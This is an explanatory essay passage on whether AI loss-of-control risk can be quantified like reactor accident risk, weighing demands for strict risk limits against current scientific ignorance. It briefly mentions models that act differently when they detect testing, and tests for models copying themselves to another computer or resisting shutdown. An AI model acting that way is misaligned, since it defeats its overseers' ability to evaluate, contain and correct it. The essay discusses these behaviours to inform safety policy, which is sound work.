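Engineers estimate a reactor's accident risk by combining failure rates for pumps and valves, which they have observed for decades. AI developers have no comparable data for loss of control. Bengio and colleagues call the assessment of this risk "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". Bloomfield and Rushby add that nobody understands in detail how a trained model works, and that there is no theory for turning test results into quantified confidence about its behaviour.

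Another weakness of AI tests is that models can now often tell when they are being tested, according to Bengio and colleagues. Unlike a pump, which fails at the same rate whether or not engineers are watching, a model may behave differently during a test, so even a million successful tests may be weak evidence of what it will do in use.

Advocates can answer that this ignorance is the reason for their demand. Russell objects that companies cannot justify their figures, and he thinks they should have to do so before deployment. Engels and colleagues argue that any progress towards measuring the risk is valuable when expert estimates range from negligible to very high. Researchers can already measure some components of the risk, for example by testing whether a model copies itself to another computer or resists shutdown, but these tests do not show how likely a complete loss of control is.

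The advocates' answer is a convincing argument for caution, but it changes what the demand means. If nobody can currently demonstrate a risk of one in 100 million, a rule that requires this bans the most powerful systems until the science improves. The Future of Life Institute appears comfortable with that, since its grade for a company takes into account support for the statement on superintelligence. Governments that adopt such a rule should justify it as a ban and address the benefits that people would give up, because the comparison with reactors suggests that a competent company could meet the standard today.

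Developers are more likely to meet a strict limit if they can show that a system lacks the means to cause the harm. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a nuclear power reactor, which cannot explode like an atomic bomb because its core does not contain enough fissile material. This argument is stronger than any calculation that an explosion is unlikely. Song and colleagues similarly propose research on AI systems that lack at least one of autonomy, general ability and high intelligence, because they consider systems that combine all three the hardest to control. AlphaFold is highly capable at predicting the shapes of proteins but has neither autonomy nor general ability, so it is easy to control. The argument does not apply to the general-purpose agents that AI companies are now working hardest to build.
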